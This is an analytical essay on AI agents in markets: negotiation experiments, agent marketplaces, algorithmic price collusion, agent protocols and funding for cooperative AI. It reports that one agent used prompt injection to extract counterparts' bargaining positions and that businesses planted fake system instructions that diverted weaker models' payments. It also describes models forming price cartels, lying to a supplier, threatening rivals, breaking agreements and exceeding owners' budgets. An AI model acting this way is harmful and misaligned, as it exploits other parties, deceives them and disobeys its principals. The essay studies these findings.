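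OpenAI's o3 got the best prices, both as a buyer and as a seller. But as a seller it closed fewer deals than average at every budget level. GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B, two of the weakest models, closed more deals than average, but at thin margins. Sellers that combined good prices with a reasonable number of deals made the highest total profits. GPT-4.1 earned about 13 times as much as GPT-3.5, and DeepSeek-R1 about 12 times as much.

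To see how much is lost when models are mismatched, the researchers compared 39 negotiations that ended in a deal regardless of which models took part. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1 and some weaker models.

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average discount from retail price | Average payment, compared with two R1 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2.1% higher |
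| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1.1% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 6.9% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14.1% lower |

Because every pairing closed these deals, the joint gain was always the same, and the stronger agent's advantage came entirely out of the other side's share. Having a weak agent hurt sellers more than buyers. The last column also understates the seller's loss, since the seller must cover its costs out of the price. If an item retails at $100 and costs the seller $70, raising the discount from 6.1 to 17.4 per cent cuts the profit from $23.90 to $12.60.

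Among six Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones got bigger discounts as buyers and gave smaller discounts as sellers. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) tested frontier models and reports that exploitative bargaining persists despite advances in capability.

Stronger models were also better at avoiding deals that should not happen. Some budgets in the experiment were below the seller's cost, so no price could satisfy both sides. Qwen2.5-7B went over the buyer's budget in 11.8 per cent of cases and sold below cost in 7.9 per cent, compared with 1.7 and 0.5 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Some of the weak models' high deal rates therefore came from breaking their owners' instructions, so a high deal rate is not always a sign of cooperation. Weak buyers also tended to keep haggling after the seller had named its lowest price.

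### The same model with different instructions

When an agreement covers several issues, a negotiator can increase the joint gain by conceding on those that matter more to the other side. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition that included such cases. In it, 253 people wrote instructions for AI agents, which held about 120,000 negotiations over a tenancy, a job offer and the sale of a chair. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so differences in their results came from the instructions, not the strength of the model.

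The researchers had another model score the instructions for warmth and dominance. Warm agents reached agreement more often, and in the tenancy and job negotiations they earned more points and created more joint value overall. But when they reached a deal, they got less out of it than colder agents did. Dominant agents got more out of the deals they closed, but those deals created less joint value. Affonso found that how often a model cooperates in a dilemma doesn't predict how much it demands in bargaining, but here, instructions to be friendly did affect an agent's share.

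The overall winner did well at both enlarging the gain and claiming it. Before negotiating, it followed instructions to reason in writing about its own priorities, acceptable prices and what the other side probably wanted. It reached agreement in 81 per cent of its negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for joint value and the 93rd for its own share. Its counterparts rated the experience highly.

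In one negotiation competition between AI agents, the agent that claimed the most value for itself used prompt injection, embedding commands in its messages that made the other agent reveal its bargaining position. It then pressed for the best price the other would accept. Its counterparts rated the experience among the worst in the competition.

### Finding the right partner

A buyer can also gain by finding a seller who offers what it needs. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft researchers built to study this. Each customer's agent looks for a restaurant or building contractor that meets all of the customer's requirements, and talks to the businesses' agents before paying. A satisfactory purchase is worth twice the average price to the customer, and an unsatisfactory one is worth nothing. If a meal costs $10 on average, a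 customer who pays that price gains $10 at a suitable restaurant and loses $10 at an unsuitable one. That $20 difference is far more than haggling would usually save.

When each customer's agent received the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. When the agents had to search for themselves, they did worse, though the commercial models still beat the simple rule of choosing the cheapest business with the right items. With 100 search results instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, by 44 per cent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and by 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.

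Part of the problem was that the agents hardly compared offers. Every model chose the first proposal it received 60 to 100 per cent of the time, and in most tests the third proposal was almost never chosen. If real agents behaved this way, businesses would gain more from replying quickly than from offering a better or cheaper product.

More capable models resisted manipulation better. Some businesses made false claims about awards or planted fake system instructions in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to these tactics, while GPT-4o and two small open models often sent all their payments to the business that planted the instructions. Greater capability seems to have protected customers from exploitation, but it does not seem to have made their agents wait for a second offer.

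### A market among Anthropic's staff

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial in which AI agents traded real goods for people. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude in short interviews what they wanted to buy and sell, and each got a budget of $100. Their agents then traded in the company's chat system without consulting them. The company ran the market four times and carried out the deals from one run, in which every agent was Claude Opus 4.5. That run produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

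In two of the other runs, a random half of the agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same items, Opus agents got $2.68 more as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers. These differences were substantial, since half of all items sold for $12 or less. With the same buyer and seller, a broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was, so the seller's extra $27 came from the buyer.

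The two extra deals may not mean that Opus enlarged the market, because people were competing for the same goods and an Opus user's extra deal could have been one that a Haiku user missed. The four runs produced 782 deals in total. The all-Opus run that Anthropic carried out had 186, and the other three averaged about 199. Two of those three included Haiku agents, so these totals give no sign that weaker agents led to fewer deals.

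The people with the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on average, where 4 means fair to both sides, and people with Opus rated theirs at 4.05. Anthropic also showed participants the results of all four runs without telling them which model had represented them in each. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance.

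User satisfaction is weak evidence that an agent negotiates well. A person who would have paid $30 for a lamp and got it for $25 has no way to know that another agent would have got it for $22. They may also have cared more about which items they got than about a few dollars.

Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on sales or prices, whereas instructions mattered a great deal in the competition. But the competitors wrote and tested detailed strategies, while Anthropic's staff mostly expressed a preference in an interview. With only 69 participants, the trial could also have missed a modest effect.

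### When sellers cooperate against buyers

Negotiators can also gain by cooperating with their rivals. Trivedi and colleagues cite pricing algorithms that did this at customers' expense. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers do this without an explicit agreement.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit, but the two couldn't communicate. They were told to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion, and quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. When the instructions repeated the importance of profit, the agents earned nearly as much as a monopolist who owned both firms. When the instructions instead added that a lower price usually sells more, prices were lower but still above the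 competitive level.

The agents' behaviour resembled the strategies that sustain cooperation in repeated games. When one cut its price, the other tended to cut its own for several rounds. To test whether fear of a price war kept prices up, the researchers rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's notes with a plan to avoid a price war, and reran the simulation from that point. The agent then set substantially higher prices.

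*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) used a similar market with four sellers, who each pay 1 to produce a unit. At the competitive price of 1.33, each seller makes a profit of 0.08 per round. If all four charge the monopoly price of 2.05, each makes 0.20. But if one of them drops to 1.50, its profit rises to 0.34 while each of the others makes only 0.08. The four together then earn 0.58 instead of 0.80, so the sellers face a social dilemma.

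The same demand formula implies that, at a common price *p*, customers in this market together gain 0.25 × ln(4e^((2 − *p*)/0.25) + 1) compared with buying nothing.

| Price charged by all four sellers | Sellers' total profit | Customers' total gain | Everyone's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 (competitive) | 0.33 | 1.02 | 1.35 |
| 2.05 (monopoly) | 0.80 | 0.36 | 1.16 |

The higher price is a Pareto improvement for the sellers, but customers lose 0.66 while the sellers gain only 0.48. Some customers who would have bought at the lower price buy nothing, so the gains from those sales are lost.

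Lee tested one inexpensive model from each of four developers, with reasoning at its lowest setting. When the same model ran all four firms, Claude Haiku 4.5 captured on average 79 per cent of the extra profit available from collusion, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 72 per cent and a DeepSeek model 24 per cent. GPT-5 Nano's prices drifted above the monopoly level in most runs, but its firms earned less on average than they would have under competition, so a high price alone is not evidence that sellers are cooperating well.

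Even the successful collusion seems to have depended partly on inertia. Claude and Gemini opened with high prices, lowered them during the first 30 rounds and then mostly stopped changing them. After that, when a rival undercut them, they cut their own price only about one time in five. In four of Gemini's 20 runs, all the firms stayed at their opening price of 3.00 and made less than half the competitive profit.

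In markets that mixed the models, the DeepSeek model earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 Nano. Gemini kept the market price up, and its rivals profited by charging a few cents less. A more capable seller might be better at enforcing a high price, or it might detect that undercutting usually goes unpunished.

### Price-fixing by email

Sellers can agree on prices more easily when they can talk to each other. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, has them run competing vending machines at the same location for a simulated year. In one contest against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. It formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. It also lied to a supplier about a cheaper competing quote and planned to make a rival dependent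 on it for stock.

Opus 4.8 fixed prices too. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* describes a run in which the model considered whether a rival might report it for collusion, then agreed to a price-fixing deal and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 per cent. It threatened other agents with a price war if they broke the agreement. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a forum post, reports that every model tested in a simulated auction used a chat channel to agree on minimum prices.

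These agreements did not always last. In a later contest between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). TechFeed reports final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. One contest can't show that breaking the agreement put GPT-5.6 Sol ahead, but the model was able to propose a cooperative deal and willing to exploit those who kept to it.

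The setting also encourages ruthlessness. In at least one series of these contests, the instructions included a threat to shut down agents that made too little profit, according to *Andon Labs*, a page about the company's tests. The agents might behave less ruthlessly under ordinary business instructions, although Fish and colleagues' agents kept prices high without any such threat.

### Does collusion show that competence grows?

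The pricing experiments are some of the better evidence for the optimists. Nobody trained these models to collude, and in Fish and colleagues' study they were instructed only to seek profit, yet they found an arrangement that left all the sellers better off. Fish and colleagues cite a study that found a similar pattern in human managers. Those with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while those with weaker skills overestimated how much they would gain by undercutting, fought more price wars and earned less.

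The evidence that collusion increases with capability is weaker. Fish and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-5.2, released about two years after the original tests, at a high reasoning setting. Its average price was about 1.79, roughly 70 per cent of the way from the competitive price for two sellers (about 1.47) to the monopoly price (about 1.93). GPT-4 had already come that close or closer to the monopoly price in some runs with the same instructions, so the much more capable model still colluded, but not clearly more than GPT-4 had. Lee's inexpensive models were in the same price tier but differed enormously in how well they colluded.

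Sellers' prices are also unusually easy to coordinate, because each seller can see what the others charge, they meet again every round, and they all want higher prices. When a buyer and a seller negotiate, the buyer wants a lower price and the seller a higher one, and each hides what they would accept. A model that coordinates well with other sellers may therefore still take most of the gain when it bargains with a weaker buyer, or lose a deal by asking for too much.

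## Whether commercial demand supplies cooperative competence

In the pricing experiments, models whose only goal was profit came to cooperate on their own. A broader argument is that companies, also seeking profit, will pay developers for agents that can deal with other companies' agents, so researchers who study cooperation for its own sake will add little.

### Why the market might be enough

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economics chapter on markets full of AI agents, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect people to want AI agents, like human ones, to be "capable, knowledgeable, and faithful", meaning that the agent acts successfully, knows its owner's preferences and serves its owner's interests.

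A capable agent has to be able to reach agreements. A tenant's agent that writes well but can't close a deal with a landlord's agent is no use to the tenant. AI agents are also cheap to run, so one can ask many suppliers for quotes at once, or start negotiating in January 2026 over a rental for summer 2027. An agent's owner loses out whenever a worthwhile deal falls through, and can switch to a product that closes more of them.

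A marketplace that takes a fee on each sale earns nothing when talks fail, so it gains from better trading rules as well as better agents. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of deferred acceptance, a procedure for matching people with jobs. Each job seeker applies to their favourite employer. Each employer provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choice, and so on until no rejected applicant has anyone left to try. At the end, no job seeker and employer would both rather have each other than the match they got. Few markets use the procedure because people find it tiring to produce the long rankings it needs. An agent could produce a ranking from a paragraph describing what its owner wants.

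Software is also easy to copy, so once a developer has trained a skill for its largest customers, it can offer that skill to small ones too. Companies are already acting on their common interest. PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reports that rival AI companies are working together on protocols, the shared rules that let agents communicate.

### Teams with one owner

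The argument works best when one company owns all the agents, because it then keeps everything they gain by cooperating. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) describes such a system from Harvard's Kempner Institute, in which between 10 and 17 agents bid virtual money for the chance to do the next step of a task. Agents whose steps help finish the task earn money, while those that keep doing unhelpful things lose money and may be dropped. On a set of mathematics problems, a group built on Llama 3.1 improved from 15.9 to 57 per cent after practice, compared with 51.9 per cent for a single agent built on the same model. When the researchers removed parts of the market, such as the auction, results generally got worse.

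A company has good reason to pay for such a system because it benefits from every extra correct answer. It can also write the rules, hand out the money and remove an agent that doesn't contribute. Two rival companies have no common owner who could do this for them, so progress on teams inside a company may not carry over to dealings between companies.

Even inside a company, demand doesn't immediately produce agents that cooperate well. Software companies would benefit from coding agents that can share a job, yet pairs in *CooperBench* succeeded half as often as a single agent.

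### A common language

Companies will also pay for common message formats. If 150 organisations each built a separate connection to every other one, they would need 11,175 connections. With a shared format, each only has to adopt it once. Nobody gains by secretly using a different format, so this is a coordination problem rather than a social dilemma.

The main format for messages between agents is the Agent2Agent Protocol, or A2A, which Rijo (2026) explains in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*. If a shop's agent wants a haulier's agent to move a pallet, it first fetches the haulier's "agent card", a file that lists what the agent can do and how to log in. It then logs in and sends a message. The haulier's agent either answers directly or opens a task with its own reference number. The task can pause while the haulier's agent waits for more information, and it ends as completed, failed, cancelled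 or rejected. The shop's agent sees only what the haulier's agent chooses to return, not its reasoning.

Google announced the A2A protocol in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software, two months later. The Agentic AI Foundation, which took over the project in August 2026, dates the first stable version to March 2026. More than 150 organisations supported the standard by April 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), the project's own announcement, gave the same figure in August and added that companies were using the standard in supply chains and financial services. Google, Amazon and Microsoft had built it into their cloud platforms.

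*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, found that six supported A2A, all of them business platforms. Twenty supported the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to tools and data. An agent may support a standard without using it. The survey came out a month before A2A's stable version, so the gap may have narrowed. But the incentives would lead one to expect a gap, because a company gains from connecting its agent to its own tools whatever anyone else does, while A2A is useful only if the company's partners adopt it too.

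Payment companies are building systems to record and enforce what customers allow AI agents to buy. In November 2026, The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* described an agent that bought a cup of coffee while Mastercard's system recorded what the customer had authorised. A related product lets a business list what its agents may buy and set spending limits, which the system enforces when an agent pays. EMVCo, the card companies' joint standards body, is developing a way for everyone involved in a card payment to see what the customer allowed the agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

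Few agents are spending money yet. The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* reports that Mastercard's chief executive, Michael Miebach, said the market's volumes were not yet significant and called its current arrangements a patchwork. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single commerce protocol will win.

### What the protocols leave open

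The A2A protocol can carry an offer to sell for 70, but it does not help the agents discover that adding delivery would suit both of them better. *InterSAGE* (2026), which proposes its own protocol, observes that existing ones overwhelmingly deal with how agents find each other, exchange messages and use tools.

Companies need more than a way for agents to exchange messages before they can trust each other's agents. The Agent Name Service links each agent to a web domain that its operator controls and records it in a public log, according to It's FOSS's *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation*. A company can then check who is behind an agent, but it still has to decide what the agent may do. *AgentRFC* (2026), a security analysis, points out that the A2A protocol doesn't specify how much authority an agent can pass on, when it needs consent or how to cancel its credentials.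 *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds that the participants need separate arrangements to give an agent legal authority.

Governments also haven't settled how to identify AI agents and establish on whose behalf they act. The US standards agency NIST received about 650 responses when it asked for advice on this. It is still looking for baseline requirements, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*.

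Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, checked whether five protocols would let a group of agents govern itself. None supports voting, recording dissent or passing a decision to a person. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol comes closest to supporting bargaining, with standard messages for making, accepting, rejecting and countering proposals. ERC-8004, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, lets agents leave signed ratings of one another.

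The comparison judges the protocols on a task their designers did not set out to solve, and a message format isn't at fault for omitting something that another layer can supply. A2A also lets developers add extensions. In June 2026, Kang and Diponegoro thought extensions could narrow the gap considerably within a year, although nobody had proposed one for governance.

| Question | What the standards provide | What they leave open |
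|---|---|---|
| Can the agents understand each other? | Agent cards, messages and tasks | A standard directory to search |
| Who is behind the agent? | A name tied to a web domain | Whether that party is honest |
| Did the owner allow this purchase? | A record of consent, spending limits | Whether the purchase was a good one |
| Will the other side deliver? | Ratings, in one draft standard | Enforcement if it does not |
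| Is the deal fair and efficient? | Standard messages for offers | How to find better terms and divide the gain |

The evidence on language models is most mixed on the questions that are still open. In CoopEval, models did well with software-enforced contracts but used reputation poorly. A standard format for ratings won't help much until agents can interpret the ratings.

### Who pays for the other side's gain

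Suppose an ordinary agent closes a deal worth 60 and splits it evenly with its partner, so its client gets 30. A developer could make the agent better at problem-solving, so that it finds terms that raise the total to 80 and its client gets 40 from an even split. Or the developer could make it a harder bargainer, so that it takes three quarters of the original 60 and its client gets 45. The client would pay up to 10 more for the problem-solver and up to 15 more for the hard bargainer, even though only the problem-solver creates new value.

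Suppose both sides buy one of the improved agents. A single problem-solver is enough to find the better terms, but two hard bargainers fail to agree one time in five.

| | Partner buys a problem-solver | Partner buys a hard bargainer |
|---|---|---|
| **Client buys a problem-solver** | Client 40, partner 40 | Client 20, partner 60 |
| **Client buys a hard bargainer** | Client 60, partner 20 | Client 24, partner 24 |

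The hard bargainer is the better purchase whatever the partner does, so the choice of agent is itself a prisoner's dilemma.

An agent could have both skills, as the winner of Vaccaro and colleagues' negotiation competition did. If both clients bought such an agent, and the agents still failed to agree one time in five, each client would get 32 on average. Clients will therefore pay for problem-solving, but only up to their own share of the benefit. If the skill added 15 to the price of handling each deal, neither client would buy it for a gain of 10, although together they would gain 20.

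This changes if one developer serves both sides, as Anthropic did in its staff market. It could charge both clients for a skill that enlarges their deals, but it could also sell each of them a stronger bargainer. Shahidi and colleagues note that human agents command high fees in contests where one side wins and the other loses. AI agents should be cheaper because they are easy to copy, but if they bargain better with more computing power, their price could rise with the stakes. If both clients double their spending to keep up with each other, they may end up with the same split as before while the developer earns twice as much.

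Marketplaces also have mixed incentives. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors. A bowling-shoe agent may work better on its platform because it has access to the platform's data. But it may steer users towards options the platform prefers, and they can't take it elsewhere. A platform might also block outside agents. So a marketplace that wants more sales may still not want agents that compare its offers with a rival's.

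Whoever writes the standards for AI agents can influence whether commercial demand supplies cooperative competence. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) lists Walmart, Shopify and Stripe among the companies developing rules for how people's agents deal with businesses. These companies want the system to work, but they sell to consumers or serve businesses that do, and their interests differ from consumers' on price and on access to rivals.

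Commercial demand for cooperative competence is weakest where the benefit goes to people outside the deal. For example, each job applicant gains by sending more AI-written applications, but employers have to read them all. Sometimes the party that bears the burden can charge for it. Cloudflare, which handles internet traffic for many websites, now lets site owners charge agents for reading their pages. This works because the owners can block them. The customers of colluding sellers have no such power, and the market may supply more cooperation between those sellers than is good for everyone else.

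The Cooperative AI Foundation lists agent properties that affect cooperation, and clients have more reason to pay for some than for others. They will pay for an agent that is persuasive and hard to exploit. They have less reason to pay for one that keeps its commitments even when breaking them would benefit it, and almost none to pay for one that punishes strangers for breaking a norm, since the benefit goes mostly to others.

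### Whether markets punish bad partners

Defenders of the market reply that nobody will deal with an agent that cheats or squeezes its partners, so its owner will have to replace it. Repeated dealing does change the incentives. In the example above, a client who expects to meet the same partner again gains 20 once by switching to a hard bargainer, then loses 16 in every later deal if the partner switches too. The threshold formula for repeated games implies that two problem-solvers can keep cooperating if the chance of another deal is at least 20/36, or about 56 per cent. Long-standing suppliers often meet that condition. CoopEval's simulation of users switching to higher-earning models also supports the reply, at least where a suitable mechanism was in place.

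To punish an agent, though, others must be able to recognise it. Only seven of the 30 agents in the *2025 AI Agent Index* published stable technical details that a website could use to verify them, and 21 had no documented practice of telling people they were dealing with an AI. The Agent Name Service would help, but a cheat can register a new domain. Shahidi and colleagues discuss stronger remedies, such as digital identity documents or a system that uses iris scans to prove that each member is a different person, but warn that a system of this second kind would need mass adoption to make a large difference.

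The injured party must also notice the harm. Anthropic's staff did not seem to notice when a weaker model got them worse prices, and the customers' agents in Magentic Marketplace usually took the first offer. Finally, the injured party needs another supplier to turn to. A client who gets 20 from a hard bargainer is still better off than with no deal, and will accept unless another supplier offers more. Markets are therefore likely to punish broken promises more reliably than hard bargains, and to punish both less where there are few suppliers.

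### Signs of neglect and supply

If buyers cared a lot about how agents treat other agents, the leaderboards they consult should include tests of it. In April 2026, three leaderboards tracked hundreds of benchmarks, but Tewolde and colleagues could identify only two benchmarks that concerned multi-agent systems. One was a set of financial knowledge tests, which measure little about how a model treats others. The other was Andon Labs' Vending-Bench, where a good result isn't necessarily a sign of a good partner because models have colluded on prices in its contests.

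The count measures what the leaderboards display, not the amount of research. Academic teams have built many of the tests described in earlier sections, and Wu and colleagues have since tested the newest commercial models as teammates. Developers may also run tests they don't publish.

Developers leave large gaps in what they publish about their agents. The *2025 AI Agent Index* looked for 240 items of information about the safety, evaluation and social impact of its 30 agents and found nothing public for 135 of those items. Business platforms had the largest share missing, at 66 per cent. These figures cover safety in general, so they don't show how many developers test their agents' conduct towards other agents. A company that wanted to compare products on that basis would probably find little public information, though Anthropic's report on its staff market is an exception.

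Public funding has begun to address part of the gap. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending nearly £50 million on a programme to help AI agents coordinate securely, according to its *Scaling Trust*. The programme's director, Alex Obadia, shares Krier's premise that AI is cutting transaction costs. In the programme's thesis, Obadia (2026) imagines agents as people's "faithful representatives", each holding private information and pursuing its own objectives.

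ARIA is paying for free, open tools for negotiating and for reporting results that others can check. It also funds theory, including three research centres. Teams can receive between £100,000 and £3 million for projects of 3 to 18 months, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. Marro's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* describes one early project, which studied whether language-model agents that don't trust each other can design, negotiate and follow their own rules of interaction. These are sensible things for a public agency to fund, because a company would find it hard to profit from work that its competitors can use for free.

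The programme is evidence that this work is neglected, because ARIA evidently expected the market to leave it undone, though the programme also makes it less neglected. Its focus on security covers only part of the problem, since two agents can exchange verified messages and keep every promise but still miss the deal that would have suited both best.

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in this area, points out that human societies restrain conflict through norms, laws and institutions, and that most equivalents for AI agents don't exist yet. It sees strong financial incentives to deploy more independent agents anyway. The foundation exists to promote this research, so it is not neutral, but its account of the missing institutions matches what the protocols leave out.

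ARIA's largest experiment will be the Arena, a physical site where AI agents run organisations in a small economy, making payments, operating machines and selling real products. Some teams will compete to run successful organisations, and others will earn rewards for finding weaknesses in them. ARIA is building the site with partners including Andon Labs. It had planned to open the Arena in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects to open it in early 2027. ARIA wants secure dealings to emerge as winning strategies, but which strategies win will depend largely on the scoring. If a team's score is its own organisation's profit, agents may win by fixing prices, as they did in the vending contests. A score that also counted customers' and suppliers' gains would reward the problem-solving that individual buyers have too little reason to pay for.
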